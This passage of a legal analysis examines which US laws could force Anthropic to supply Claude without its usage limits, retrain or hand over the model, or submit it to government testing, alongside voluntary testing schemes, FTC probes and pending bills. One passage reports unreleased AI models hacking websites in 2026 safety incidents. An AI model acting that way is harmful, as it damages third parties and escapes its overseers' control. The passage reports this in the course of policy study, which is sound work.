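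But priority would not have solved the Pentagon's problem, because it already had access to Claude and its complaint was about the terms. The Pentagon could have added a rating to its existing contract, but that would have left the two limits in place, because a rating obliges a supplier to follow "the terms of the contract" (Department of Energy, *Priorities and Allocations Program*, 2026). The Pentagon needed a new contract without the limits and a way to make Anthropic accept it.

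### Claude without the contractual limits

Here the argument depends on whether Claude without the limits is the same product. The government would say yes, because the model's weights and abilities are the same and only the paperwork is different. Anthropic would say that the limits are part of the service it sells, and that the government is demanding a product Anthropic doesn't offer to anyone. Bullock did not think either side's argument was "a slam dunk".

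If the government placed a rated order, Anthropic could cite the exception for buyers who won't meet its regularly established terms of sale. The government might answer that this phrase refers to commercial matters such as price and credit, not limits on military operations. It could add that Anthropic's terms were not very regularly established, since the company was already negotiating special terms for the Pentagon. Anthropic could reply that it had never been willing to negotiate the two limits.

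Commerce could end this argument by directing Anthropic to accept the order anyway. But a regulation cannot give the department more power than Congress did, so the parties would then argue over the statute. Anthropic has a good argument that the statute does not apply, because Congress allowed the President to compel acceptance "for the purpose of assuring such priority", and Anthropic was not trying to put other customers ahead of the Pentagon. The government would emphasise the rest of the sentence, under which the President may compel anyone "he finds to be capable" of performing the contract, since Anthropic was plainly capable of serving Claude without two clauses in a contract. A court could accept either reading, but the government's would leave the words about priority with almost no effect.

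The government would do better to rely on the Act's allocation power. The President may allocate services "upon such conditions" as he thinks necessary or appropriate, and one condition could be that the Pentagon may use Claude for any lawful purpose. Rozenshtein thinks the statute's broad language arguably favours the government.

Commerce's allocation rules would be an obstacle, however. *Allocation Actions*, in the Code of Federal Regulations, lets the department use the power only when priority orders cannot secure enough supply for national defence, or when relying on them would severely disrupt the economy. The department must first write a plan that explains the supply problem, lists the sources it will draw on and estimates the effect on the civilian market. It must also distribute the burden fairly among suppliers. These rules are designed for shortages, and there was no shortage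 of Claude, so an order aimed at one company because of its contract terms would fit them poorly.

One of these rules helps Anthropic in particular. A company that receives an allocation order may not impose terms that differ from those it had before. The rule is meant to stop companies from punishing the government with worse terms, but it also implies that the old terms, which in Anthropic's case included the limits, will continue.

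The government could try to get around this by arguing that the supply of AI for the forbidden uses was zero and that no priority order could increase it. It could also change the rules. Section 4511 requires agencies to make rules through the normal process, which usually means asking for public comments first, but Commerce can move quickly. It issued the scrap order as a temporary rule that took effect on 27 August and accepted comments until November. A similar rule for AI could have been ready within weeks, though not by that Friday.

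Even if the government did all this, it would have to persuade a court that "conditions" includes removing a seller's restrictions on the buyer. The word more naturally covers conditions that the government attaches to scarce supplies, such as who may have them and for what purpose. But the President would be using an explicit power to direct the economy, which is a much stronger legal basis than Trump had in the tariff case, where the statute did not mention tariffs. The outcome is harder to predict for this order than for the other three discussed here, because the wording of the Act favours the government while Commerce's existing rules favour the company.

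### A retrained Claude

Deleting the clauses might not have given the Pentagon everything it wanted, because Claude's training would still have led it to refuse some requests. Anthropic's researchers would have had to retrain the model to change that.

A retrained Claude looks much more like a new product, and lawyers disagree about whether the DPA covers new products at all. According to Baker, the Federal Emergency Management Agency and the Department of Homeland Security have taken the view that the government can require companies to accept contracts for products they do not ordinarily make. Baker doubts this, arguing that if Congress wanted the Act to have that effect, "it ought to be clearly stated in the law", and it is not. The major questions doctrine supports the same conclusion, as does the exception in Commerce's regulation for items a company does not supply, although the department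 can waive that exception.

The broad view has some support in practice. In March 2020 President Trump told his health secretary to use the Act to make General Motors accept contracts for ventilators, which the carmaker did not normally produce. But General Motors had already started work on ventilators with a company that made them, and it did not challenge the order in court, so the episode does not settle whether the president had the power he claimed.

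The Act defines "services" to include the development of a critical technology item, so the government could also argue that retraining is a development service Anthropic performs all the time. Commerce's rules treat a "minor variation in size or design" as part of the same order, at least before production starts, and the Pentagon might claim that removing two or three refusals is a minor variation.

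That comparison is weak if the refusals are difficult to remove without affecting the rest of the model's behaviour, and Anthropic would be the main source of evidence on this. The development argument is better, but it has no obvious limit, because a capable company could develop almost any product. If meeting the definition were enough, the government could order a software company to write any program, and a court would probably want a clearer sign that Congress intended this.

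But if Anthropic already had a suitable model, such as a "helpful-only" version for internal use, a government lawyer could argue that it is an existing product that Anthropic only has to deliver. Commerce's regulation, however, makes an exception for items that a company makes only for its own use and has not sold in two years. The same exception would cover a new model that the company was using internally but had not released. Once the company had supplied such a model to even one customer, it would have to accept rated orders up to the amount it had sold. An AI company that wants to keep this defence therefore has reason to be careful about supplying internal models to favoured customers.

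The best-known attempt to force a technology company to build something is the FBI's dispute with Apple in 2015 and 2016. The FBI relied on the All Writs Act, a 1789 law that lets federal courts issue orders they need to carry out their other powers. After a mass shooting in San Bernardino, California, a magistrate judge ordered Apple to write software that would disable the limits on guessing the passcode of an attacker's iPhone. Apple objected, but the FBI found another way into the phone and dropped the case before the court ruled on the objection.

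In a separate case in New York, a magistrate judge refused to order Apple to unlock a phone. In his view, the government wanted a power that Congress "chose not to confer". Apple could already get into that phone, which ran an older version of its software, so the refusal did not depend on the burden of writing new software.

Rozenshtein thinks the government would have a stronger case against Anthropic than the FBI had against Apple, because the DPA expressly authorizes the government to compel production, while the All Writs Act only fills gaps. That seems right, since the New York judge objected that Congress had not granted the power at all, whereas in a DPA case everyone would agree that Congress had granted some power to compel and would argue about how much. But in both disputes the government asks a company's engineers to undo a protection they deliberately built into their product,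 and Rozenshtein thinks courts may be reluctant to order this even under a stronger statute.

A retraining order would also raise a free speech question if training a model counts as expression. Even if courts upheld the order, the researchers who had to carry it out could resign.

### A copy of the weights

Hegseth is not reported to have asked for Claude's weights, but a government that distrusts a supplier might want a copy that the supplier cannot switch off. The argument about new products would help the company less here, because the weights already exist. It would instead argue that the weights are an item it does not supply, because it sells only access to the model.

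The facts of the contract could weaken this argument. A model that runs on a classified network presumably has its weights stored on servers inside that network. If Anthropic had already put Claude on such servers, the government could say it wanted the same delivery again, with fewer restrictions on access. Anthropic would reply that placing an encrypted or otherwise protected model on a partner's servers is very different from handing the buyer a file it can open, copy and retrain. The strength of that reply would depend on the technical and contractual details.

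The allocation power is also a poor fit. The weights might count as a "material", which the Act defines broadly enough to include products and some technical information. But allocating means deciding how to distribute a limited supply, and a company's weights are not scarce, since anyone who has them can copy them. The order would in substance transfer an asset to the government. The original DPA covered such transfers in a separate title on requisition, which Congress let lapse. Congress would have had no reason to write that title if Title I already allowed the President to acquire any property he needed.

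The strongest order available under Title I would probably leave the weights where they are. Commerce could direct Anthropic to reserve part of its servers for the Pentagon and keep a particular version of Claude running on them until a fixed end date. The military would have reliable access, but the company would still control the model. Such an order would also be easier to undo than a transfer of the weights if a court later found it unlawful.

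### The Act's expiry and the bill to renew it

Congress has always made most of the DPA temporary. Title I was due to expire on 30 September 2026, but a stopgap spending law that Trump signed on 2 September extended it to 11 December. The House had passed that law the day before, according to Roll Call's *Funding extension clears House, avoiding shutdown threat* (2026).

At the end of November, Congress had not passed another extension. *December deadline to avoid US government shutdown looms* (Trapnell, 2026) reports that lawmakers expected another stopgap lasting until February or March, and that the White House had suggested 31 March. A new spending law would extend the DPA only if Congress included the extension in it, as it did in September.

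If Title I lapsed, the President could not use it to issue new orders of the kind Hegseth threatened. The provision on domestic energy supplies continues even if the rest of the Act expires, and Commerce could still rate some military orders under the Selective Service Act and related laws. But these powers would not obviously replace the broad allocation power, which the government would most want in a dispute over contract terms.

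The U.S. House of Representatives' *DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026), or H.R. 7688, would renew the Act for longer, to September 2031. The bill's sponsors introduced it on 25 February, the day after Hegseth met Amodei, and the House Financial Services Committee approved it 41–0 in April. As of August, the Senate still had no matching bill.

The bill would narrow Title I. It would remove the words "or appropriate", so the President could act only when he thinks an order is necessary for the national defence. He could control the civilian market only in a declared national emergency, natural disaster or public health emergency, and only for a year, with one possible extension of up to 180 days. The bill would also raise the maximum fine for disobeying an order from $10,000 to $100,000.

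The bill puts the emergency requirement in subsection (b), alongside the findings about scarcity, so like them it would apply only to control of the civilian market. A future defence secretary could still direct an order at a single AI company without a declared emergency. The Congressional Research Service instead reads the requirement as a limit on Title I in general, which would make the bill a significant restriction on the President. The removal of "or appropriate" would slightly help a company facing such an order, which could argue that the order was unnecessary because other companies were willing to supply a similar model without the limits. However, judges rarely second-guess a president's view of what national defence requires.

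Another part of the bill might even make such an order easier by letting agencies waive or revise their own regulations to speed up the purchase of critical technologies. If AI models counted as a critical technology, Commerce might be able to set aside the rules that make allocation a last resort and protect a company's existing terms. Those rules are among Anthropic's best defences against an order to supply Claude without limits. The bill's changes to Title I also do not specify whether the government can order a product that a company does not make, which was Baker's question.

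## Powers to demand information and test a model

Section 705 of the Defense Production Act (50 U.S.C. § 4555, *Investigations; records; reports; subpoenas; right to counsel*) gives the government a separate power to find out which models a company has and what they can do. President Trump rescinded President Biden's 2023 reporting order in January 2025, but the statute did not change, so a later order could require the reports again.

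It is much less clear that the same power would let officials test or copy a model themselves. The Trump administration has so far avoided the question by asking companies to volunteer.

### What section 705 allows

Under section 705 the President may demand information and reports, make companies keep records, take sworn testimony, and inspect "books, records, and other writings, premises or property". These powers apply to "any person", so he could also send a demand to the cloud company that rents servers to an AI developer, or to an outside laboratory that has tested the developer's models.

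The demand has to serve the enforcement or administration of the Act, but the President has discretion over what is "necessary or appropriate" for that purpose. In 2003 Congress added that the power covers studies of whether American industry can support the national defence. An agency doesn't need to suspect a company of wrongdoing or have a rated order in mind.

The President must issue regulations ensuring that an inquiry begins only after a competent authority has defined its scope and purpose, and only if no federal or other responsible agency already has adequate data. The second condition could cause difficulty for an administration that also tests models by agreement. If the National Security Agency (NSA) had just spent 30 days testing a model, the Commerce Department would have to explain why it still needed to question the company about it.

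If a company ignores a subpoena, a court can order it to comply and punish it for contempt. Wilful refusal is also a crime, with the same maximum penalties as disobeying a Title I order. The President can also ask a court for an injunction enforcing any provision of the Act, under the Act's next section.

A company can ask for the information it hands over to be kept confidential. Officials then may not publish or disclose it unless the President determines that withholding it is contrary to the interest of the national defence. An official who wilfully breaks this rule risks the same fine and prison term. The rule protects trade secrets from outsiders but does not restrict what the government itself does with the information.

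The power should also outlast the rest of the Act, because Congress granted it for as long as the Act is in effect "and for a period of two years thereafter". If the Act lapses on 11 December 2026, the President could arguably keep demanding information until December 2028. A note in the Code refers to the Act's general termination date for section 705, but the two-year clause would have no effect if the section expired with the rest of the Act. Justifying the purpose of a demand would be the harder problem after a lapse, because much less of the Act would be left to administer.

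### Biden's reporting order

Executive Order 14110, which Biden signed in October 2023, required companies developing or intending to develop "dual-use foundation models" to report on their training, security and safety tests. The term meant broadly capable models that could pose serious risks to security or public safety. The reports had to state who held the model weights and include the results of red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave or reveal dangerous abilities. The order did not name the section of the Defense Production Act it relied on, but LawAI concluded from the order's wording and Commerce's later statements that it was section 705.

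Until the Commerce Department wrote its own definition, Biden's order applied the reporting duty to any model trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, or 10^23 if the training data consisted mainly of biological sequences such as DNA. The order also required reports on very large computing clusters. A threshold based on computing power is crude because it misses dangerous models trained with less of it, but a company can work out before it starts training whether it will have to report.

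By 29 January 2024, the Commerce Department was already requiring reports, although it had not yet published a rule. In September 2024 it proposed one that would have required a developer to report every quarter if it had crossed the threshold or planned to do so within six months. The developer would then have had 30 days to answer the department's questions. The rule was still a proposal when Trump rescinded Biden's order on 20 January 2025.

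Republican officials, libertarian commentators and some technology lobby groups had questioned whether the reporting duties were legal. They objected that the Act is about production, not restriction, and that AI did not present a national emergency. LawAI found both objections legally dubious, and they look weak against the text. Section 705 grants a power to collect information, and a duty to report does not stop anyone from producing anything. The section also does not require an emergency.

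The critics have a better argument from history. Commerce had mostly used section 705 for surveys that captured the state of an industry at one moment. It completed one on the supply chains of the information and communications technology industry in February 2022, and its last survey of the AI sector dated from 1994. Biden's order instead required ongoing reports about products still in development. Even the surveys had troubled President George H. W. Bush, who said in 1992 that collecting such data in peacetime would "intrude inappropriately" into the lives of business owners. His remark does not bind any court, but LawAI took it as a sign of how unusual the 2023 order was. Nobody had sued over the order when LawAI was writing in 2024, and once it was rescinded, there was no order left to challenge.

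### Could officials run their own tests?

Biden's order required companies to report the results of red-teaming but did not give officials access to a model to do their own. To get that access under section 705, the government would have to rely mainly on the power to inspect "property".

The government's lawyers would argue that a model and the servers it runs on are both property, and that inspecting a machine while it is switched off reveals little. They would add that the President may obtain information by subpoena "or otherwise", which is very broad wording. The 2003 amendment also supports their case, because it covers studies of the "capabilities" of American industry, and the AI industry's capabilities are largely those of its models.

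The company would answer that inspecting and testing are different things, and that drafters usually mention testing when they mean to allow it. Rule 34 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, for instance, lets a party to a lawsuit "inspect, copy, test, or sample" the other side's documents and things. The Clean Air Act lets environmental officials inspect equipment, copy records, and sample emissions. In section 705, Congress mentioned only inspection. An official who sends a model ten thousand prompts is using the company's servers, which goes beyond inspecting them.

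The court's enforcement power under section 705 also supports the company's argument. If someone defies a subpoena, the court may order that person to testify or produce documents, but the section does not mention access to a running system. The government could seek an injunction instead, though it would first have to convince the judge that the power to inspect includes the power to test.

The government needs no special power for some kinds of testing. Anyone with an account can query a model already on sale, subject to the company's terms. Officials would need the power to compel access in the cases where a company has most reason to object: testing a model before its release, testing a version without the usual safeguards, and examining a model's internal computations, which Charnock and colleagues class as white-box access.

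It would be easier for the government to make the company do the testing. The President may "require such reports" as he finds necessary, and companies that answer an industrial survey already have to compile figures they did not have before. An order to run specified tests and report the results would go further, because running an experiment involves more than filling in a form, but it would stay much closer to the statute's text than sending officials in to run the tests. The government could demand the raw outputs along with the summary and question staff under oath about how they ran the tests. This would address much of Kwon and Casper's objection that state regulators see only summaries.

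A court would very probably uphold a demand for the results of tests that a company has already run, and might well uphold an order to run new ones. It could rule either way on whether officials may test a model themselves. The government would have a better chance with a single inspection for a stated purpose than with a standing requirement for every new model, and the Fourth Amendment's limits on searches would also apply. Even if courts upheld all of these demands, section 705 would not let the government delay a release while officials finished testing.

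### Could officials copy the weights?

At first sight, the text is more favourable to copying. Weights are numbers in a file, so they are information in the ordinary sense, and the section allows a company to supply a certified "true copy" of its records instead of the originals, or to agree with the government on a statement of what the records contain. A company loses nothing by giving away a duplicate of a ledger, but a duplicate of a frontier model is worth nearly as much as the original.

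But the provision on copies concerns "books, records, or other documentary evidence", and a model does not fit that list well. Ledgers and test reports are evidence of what a company has done, while a model's weights are the product it sells access to. If "information" included every product stored as a file, officials could use section 705 to collect any film, computer program or chip design in the country without paying for it. The Act's title on requisition has lapsed, and it is very unlikely that the same power survived in a section on investigations.

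The purpose requirement would be a further obstacle, because the government would have to explain why administering the Act required its own copy of the model when it could get the same answers from tests run on the company's servers. If officials did obtain a copy for a study of the industry, using it to break into a foreign network would be unrelated to that study. The confidentiality rule would not prevent such use, since it covers only disclosure, but the company could argue that the President had no authority to obtain the weights for that purpose.

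Biden's order, the closest precedent, supports the same conclusion. Under it, the government asked who possessed the weights and how they were protected, but did not ask for the weights themselves. Overall, section 705 is a strong basis for demanding information, an uncertain one for testing a model and a weak one for copying it.

### Voluntary testing under Executive Order 14409

Trump's own order on frontier models, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), does not use section 705. He signed it on 2 June 2026 after scrapping an earlier draft that would have invited companies to give the government access for 90 days before a public launch, according to The Washington Times (2026). Companies reportedly worried that such a long period would delay their products or stop them from sharing models with allied governments that do their own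 safety testing. The newspaper reports that Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and the former White House adviser David Sacks were said to have opposed the draft, while OpenAI supported it. The final order cut the period to 30 days.

The order covers models with advanced cyber capabilities. The director of the NSA decides which models qualify as "covered frontier models", after consulting other officials and using a classified benchmarking process. Benchmarking is a better test of danger than the count of arithmetic operations Biden used, because it measures what a model can do, but it makes planning much harder for companies. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) reports that the threshold is also classified, and that the government will share it with developers only "as appropriate". A developer may therefore have to ask whether the order applies to its model.

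In a statement quoted by PBS, the White House said it was "NOT conducting oversight of all new models" and that so much government overreach would chill free speech and innovation. The order's disclaimer of mandatory licensing partly supports this, but the disclaimer covers only one section, and another clause preserves agencies' existing authority under other laws. Commerce could therefore send the same companies a compulsory questionnaire under section 705 without contradicting the order, if the President or his delegate defined a proper purpose.

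Before the new voluntary testing scheme, Anthropic and OpenAI had voluntarily agreed to give the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a Commerce Department agency, access to major new models before and after release. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that those agreements left out some frontier companies and did not provide for publishing the test results. It identifies similar gaps in the new scheme, in which a major developer could decline to take part, the criteria could be too narrow, and 30 days could be too short to find the risks. It also warns that collecting sensitive details about many companies' models in federal systems would give hackers a new target.

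### The unpublished framework

The order directed agencies to work out the details with the companies by 1 August. The agencies finished a framework on time but did not publish it, so most of what outsiders know comes from people who attended the briefings.

According to Axios' *Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026), the framework applies to closed models, whose weights the developer keeps private, if they are state of the art and pose national security risks. The framework does not clearly define either condition. During the 30-day review, models would be kept in high-security environments, with limits on employees' access and detailed logs of who used them. The article does not make clear whether a model would stay on the company's servers or move to the government's. If it moved, the company would be voluntarily giving the government a copy of the weights.

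Officials reportedly encouraged companies to share models as close to public release as possible, rather than early versions. Tests of these models better reflect what customers will use, but they miss a large part of the risk, which comes from models still in development. The safety incidents that alarmed Washington in 2026 included several in which unreleased models hacked websites. A government that examines models only in the last month before release would have learned of those incidents after they happened.

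The framework's secrecy has attracted more criticism than its contents. Fortune (2026) quoted Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, who called the secrecy "baffling" and objected to "secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology. Semafor reported that more than two dozen organisations from the left and the right signed a letter asking the White House to publish the framework. The nonprofit Protect Democracy sued to obtain it on 1 September under the Freedom of Information Act, which gives the public a right to government records, with certain exemptions.

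The lawsuit has produced no documents so far, but it has produced a list of them. On 30 October the government told Protect Democracy that it was withholding all 30 records it had found. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) summarises the list:

- One record is the framework itself, seven pages long and dated 31 July.
- Another is a draft executive order from May. The government cites it as the record on the scheme's legal authority, and describes it as including discussion with the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel.
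- The other 28 are messages to AI companies, sent between June and September, that identify the partners cleared to use a model before its release. The government says it derived these names from confidential customer lists that it received for national security purposes.

At least some companies have been sending the government lists of customers and getting back the names it has cleared. The order does provide for the government and companies to choose trusted partners together, and a company may welcome the help. Still, having the government clear customers before they get the product looks a lot like licensing, and *The Many Open Questions* calls it a "de facto" licensing system (Conner, 2026).

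Allen (2026), in *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*, makes Protect Democracy's case more strongly. He writes that the government set up the process "without any legislation or legal authority of any kind" and now chooses which companies can release their products. The alleged lack of authority would matter a great deal if companies faced consequences for refusing, but little if the scheme were voluntary in practice, because the government needs no statute to test a model that a company offers. In June, ten days after Trump signed the order, Commerce used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw two models, and companies deciding whether to volunteer will have noticed. A court reviewing the scheme would want to know what happens to a company that refuses, which neither the order nor the withheld records have so far shown.

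On 29 September OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed a one-page accord at the White House that calls for "four layers of controls and auditing", including outside evaluators. Trump called it "morally binding" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). The accord mentions future "laws or regulations" but does not commit anyone to them.

In October Trump's new AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, went further and announced an industry-wide mandate to report and fix safety incidents immediately. Unlike a voluntary accord, a mandate needs a legal basis. Section 705 could provide one for the duty to report, if the government tied that duty to administering the Act, but it could hardly provide one for the duty to fix.

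### The Federal Trade Commission's subpoenas

While the White House was collecting promises, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, used an ordinary investigative power. On 14 October 2026 it sent Anthropic and OpenAI civil investigative demands, a form of subpoena that the agency issues without first going to a judge. *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents* (Curi, 2026) reports that each demand was more than 50 pages long and asked for documents on security incidents and safeguards, as well as marketing materials and privacy policies.

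Twelve days later the FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives. An FTC spokesperson said people at other AI companies received similar demands, according to *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (Curi, 2026). The agency also plans to send demands to more organisations.

Unlike the powers in section 705, the FTC's powers do not expire every few years, and the FTC does not have to connect its questions to national defence. Its questions must concern practices that may be unfair or deceptive, but that is a broad category. If a company advertises its model as safe, the FTC can ask for the internal test results that would show whether the advertisement is true. It may get much of what Biden's order required developers to report this way.

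The FTC has more trouble investigating a model that nobody outside the company uses. If such a model hacked somebody else's website, that could still be an unfair practice, and the FTC is already asking about incidents. But a company like Safe Superintelligence has released no model and so has no users to mislead, which leaves a consumer protection agency very little to investigate.

The FTC can demand documents, physical objects, written answers and testimony, but this doesn't give it a right to run tests on a model. A demand for the weights would face the same objection as under section 705, and the FTC would also have to explain what consumer protection question it needs the weights to answer. If a company refuses, the FTC has to ask a court to enforce the demand, and the company can argue there that the demand is irrelevant or too burdensome.

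The agency can get more at the end of a case than at the beginning. Companies often settle with the FTC by accepting long-term orders, which can be intrusive. Facebook's 2012 settlement required independent privacy audits for 20 years. In 2021 the photo app Everalbum agreed to delete facial recognition models built with its users' pictures. A settlement with an AI company could similarly require it to let outside experts test its models for years. Anthropic has told investors that the investigation could lead to significant costs and changes to the design of its models. The FTC would need evidence of a violation to obtain such terms, though, and a company that thought it had done nothing wrong could fight in court.

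### Bills to make testing compulsory

Congress could settle most of these questions by expressly granting a power to test models. The Congressional Research Service lists several proposals. The Artificial Intelligence Civil Rights Act of 2025 (H.R. 6356) would require evaluations of certain AI models before deployment. The Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026, which was still a discussion draft in July, would set rules on transparency and on security testing of frontier models.

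Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced the most far-reaching of the testing bills, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, in September 2025. It would create a testing programme in the Department of Energy for systems trained with more than 10^26 operations, the same threshold Biden used. Developers would have to take part and hand over any material the department requested, including the weights. Nobody could deploy such a system commercially without complying. The fine would be at least $1 million a day, compared with a maximum of $10,000 under section 705.

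If this bill became law, the government would no longer have to argue that a model is a "record" or that testing is a kind of inspection. It could demand the weights only when necessary for the testing programme, so the bill would not obviously let the Pentagon use them for its own operations. Regulators would still have to wait for an external release before enforcing the rules.

The bill mentions nationalisation only as something to study. It would require the department to develop options for Congress on how to prevent or manage artificial superintelligence (AI far more capable than humans) if it seemed likely to arise, and it lists "potential nationalization" as one option. Congress would have to pass another law before officials could take over a company on that basis. The bill itself has not yet passed Congress, and if it does not become law before the current Congress ends in early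 January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

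## Emergency and wartime powers to take over facilities

Title II of the *Defense Production Act of 1950* once gave the President a general power to requisition property for defence. The power covered equipment, supplies, and the materials or facilities needed to make or operate them. The President could take the property or just its use. He first had to find that the national defence needed it, that the need was too urgent to allow for delay or a search for another supplier, and that the government had tried every other way of getting it on fair and reasonable terms.

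The owner received just compensation. An owner who rejected the amount the President set got 75% of it promptly and could sue for the rest. Once the government no longer needed the property, it had to sell land back to an owner who wanted it and, where practicable, offer equipment back too.

This title would probably have suited a demand for model weights better than any law now in force, because it covered the use of property and applied even if the company had not refused an order. But Hegseth would have struggled to use it against Anthropic in February 2026, because he would have had to show that no other company could supply what he needed.

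Title II expired on 30 June 1953 under the U.S. Congress's *Defense Production Act Amendments of 1953* (1953). According to Levin's *Evaluating the Defense Production Act* (2025), Congress also let the Act's powers over prices, wages, labour disputes and credit lapse. Congress formally repealed all of these titles in 2009, according to a note in the U.S. Code's *Defense Production Act of 1950* (2023). A president who wants to take over a company's premises must now rely on several narrower laws, which Congress wrote mainly for factories, ships, telephone lines and foreign assets.

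### Refusing a military order in peacetime

One of these laws, section 18 of the Selective Service Act of 1948 (50 U.S.C. § 3816), requires neither a war nor an emergency. Truman could have used it against the steel companies but did not. The President first places a compulsory order with the operator of a "plant, mine, or other facility" capable of producing the articles or materials he wants. If the operator refuses or fails to fill the order, the President may take immediate possession of the facility and have a government agency run it.

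To place the order, the President must determine that prompt delivery is in the interest of national security, and Congress must have authorised the purchase exclusively for the armed forces or the atomic energy programme. A civilian agency could not use this power to test AI models.

If the order is worth more than $25 million, the President must also notify the armed services committees of both houses and wait for 60 days of continuous session, during which either house may pass a resolution blocking the order. Long recesses don't count towards the 60 days, so the wait could last for months. In 1983 the Supreme Court held in *INS v. Chadha* that one house of Congress cannot cancel executive action on its own. The one-house veto is therefore probably invalid, though the notice and waiting requirements may still be valid. Congress has not raised the $25 million limit since setting it in 1973,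 so a large AI contract could easily exceed it.

A company that can't agree on a price with the government must still deliver and accept whatever price is later found to be due. The government pays fair compensation for the goods and rent for any plant it takes over, and the section sets no limit on how long the government may keep the plant. Anyone, including a company's officers, who wilfully refuses to give an order priority or to fill it commits a felony punishable by up to three years in prison and a $50,000 fine.

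The section also allows the government to order something a company does not already make, whereas the Defense Production Act leaves that question open. A facility counts as capable of producing an article if the President determines that it "can be readily converted" to do so, and the company must produce the "kind or quality" he orders. If a model is an "article" at all, an order for a retrained model would have a firmer basis here than under the Defense Production Act.

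### Powers that require a war

Section 4882 of Title 10, the title governing the armed forces, contains a similar power that applies "in time of war or when war is imminent". It was numbered section 2538 until January 2022. The President, acting through the head of any department, may order necessary products or materials of a type that a company usually makes or can make. If the company refuses, the President may take possession of a plant that makes arms, ammunition or "necessary supplies for the armed forces", or that could readily be adapted to make them.

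The government can use this power faster than the peacetime one because it faces no spending limit and does not have to wait for Congress. The department head decides what price is reasonable, and refusing to sell at that price is itself a ground for seizure. The owner is entitled to a fair rent. The section does not define imminent war, and judges would be reluctant to overrule a president who said war was imminent.

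An even broader law dates from March 1917, a month before the United States entered the First World War, and is still in the U.S. Code (50 U.S.C. § 82). In time of war, it lets the President "requisition and take over" any factory, or part of one, whether or not the government has a contract with the owner, and even if the company has not refused anything. An owner who disputes the President's figure for compensation gets half of it and may sue for the rest.

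The 1917 law also lets the President modify an existing contract for war material and take over the contractor's factory if the contractor refuses to comply with the changes. This is the closest thing in American law to a power to rewrite a supplier's terms. In a war, the President might try to use it to remove Anthropic's two limits from a Pentagon contract.

The president would have to show that the contract was for "war material", which the law defines as arms, ammunition, stores, supplies and equipment "for ships and airplanes", along with everything needed to produce them. Software that steers a drone could plausibly count as equipment for an aircraft, but a model that summarises intelligence reports could not. It is also unclear whether the power applies only in wars declared by Congress, which last declared war in 1942.

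In January 1991, during the Gulf crisis, President George H. W. Bush delegated the ordering powers in these laws to the heads of several departments, including Commerce. He expressly withheld the power to take over a plant. A Commerce official can therefore send a company a compulsory order under the 1948 or 1917 law, but only the President can order a seizure.

### Whether weights are "articles" and a data centre is a "plant"

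These laws mention articles, materials, products, supplies and war material but, unlike the Defense Production Act, not services. If the President used section 3816 to order a company to provide access to a model over a network, the company would have a strong argument that he had used the wrong law.

Whether the government could order the weights is a closer question, because it could ask for them on a hard drive. The armed forces have bought software for decades, and a court might treat a program on a disk the same as a printed manual.

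The company could answer that the value is in the data, not the disk. It could cite *ClearCorrect v. International Trade Commission* (2015), in which a federal appeals court held that "articles" in a tariff law meant material things, not digital files sent from abroad. That ruling does not control what "articles" means in a 1948 defence law, but the word's ordinary meaning in 1948 was, if anything, more limited to physical things.

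A court could rule either way on the weights. Still, the President would have a better chance of using these laws to get a copy of the weights than to get the online service, even though the company sells the service and not the weights. Replying that it doesn't supply weights would not help the company much, since the plant laws also cover things a company is merely able to produce.

Whether a data centre is a "plant" depends partly on whether model weights are articles. Section 3816 covers any "other facility" capable of producing the article, so if weights are articles, a building where a company trains its models is such a facility. A building that only runs finished models is harder to fit under the section because it produces answers, although it could also copy the weights file. Section 4882 is narrower because it requires a plant for manufacturing. The 1917 law defines a factory to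 include a building used for "any process", which is broad enough for a data centre, but the building must still be connected with ships or war material.

A wartime dispute over the retailer Montgomery Ward shows how much these words can matter. The company handled two-fifths of American mail-order business, according to Lawfare, and had claimed to be essential to the war effort when seeking thousands of government priority ratings. Its chairman, Sewell Avery, repeatedly defied the National War Labor Board, which settled wartime labour disputes. In a statement preserved by the American Presidency Project, Roosevelt complained that the government had already had to seize the company's properties twice. He ordered a wider seizure in December 1944.

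The statute in force at the time covered plants and facilities equipped to produce things useful to the war. In January 1945 a federal judge ruled the seizure unlawful because Montgomery Ward distributed goods and did not produce them. An appeals court reversed the decision two to one, but the government returned the property before the Supreme Court could rule. If an AI company relied on the trial judge's ruling today, the government would cite the appeals court and could add that an AI company, unlike a mail-order firm, makes something. If the company had promoted itself to the Pentagon as vital to national security, the government could also quote those claims against it, as it did with Avery's statements.

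### Radio stations and wire facilities

Data centres also send and receive messages, so a president might turn to section 706 of the Communications Act of 1934, headed "War powers of President" (*Telecommunications*, 47 U.S.C. § 606). JURIST's *No Congressional Approval Needed* (2025) warns that this section gives the President sweeping powers over American communications in wartime or a national emergency. That summary is accurate, but the section has different triggers for different kinds of equipment, and the triggers that matter most for AI are the hardest to meet.

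The radio power has the lowest threshold. After proclaiming a war, a threat of war, a public disaster or any "other national emergency", the President may close radio stations or let a government department use or control them, with just compensation for their owners. He may also close or take over a device "capable of emitting electromagnetic radiations", but only if it could serve as a navigational aid more than five miles away. Without that limit the power would cover every computer, but with it an ordinary server is excluded. Congress added this wording in 1951 to stop enemy aircraft from steering by American signals.

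The wire power covers cables, including the ones that connect a data centre to the internet. Congress added it in January 1942, after a congressional report noted that the authority presidents had used over wire systems in the First World War was no longer in force. To use it, the President must proclaim a state or threat of war involving the United States, so a natural disaster or an economic crisis is not enough. He can then close "any facility or station for wire communication" and remove its equipment, or let a department use or control the facility in return for just compensation. His authority ends six months after the war or threat does, or earlier if both houses of Congress vote to end it. The 1983 ruling makes that vote legally doubtful too, because the President would have no chance to veto it.

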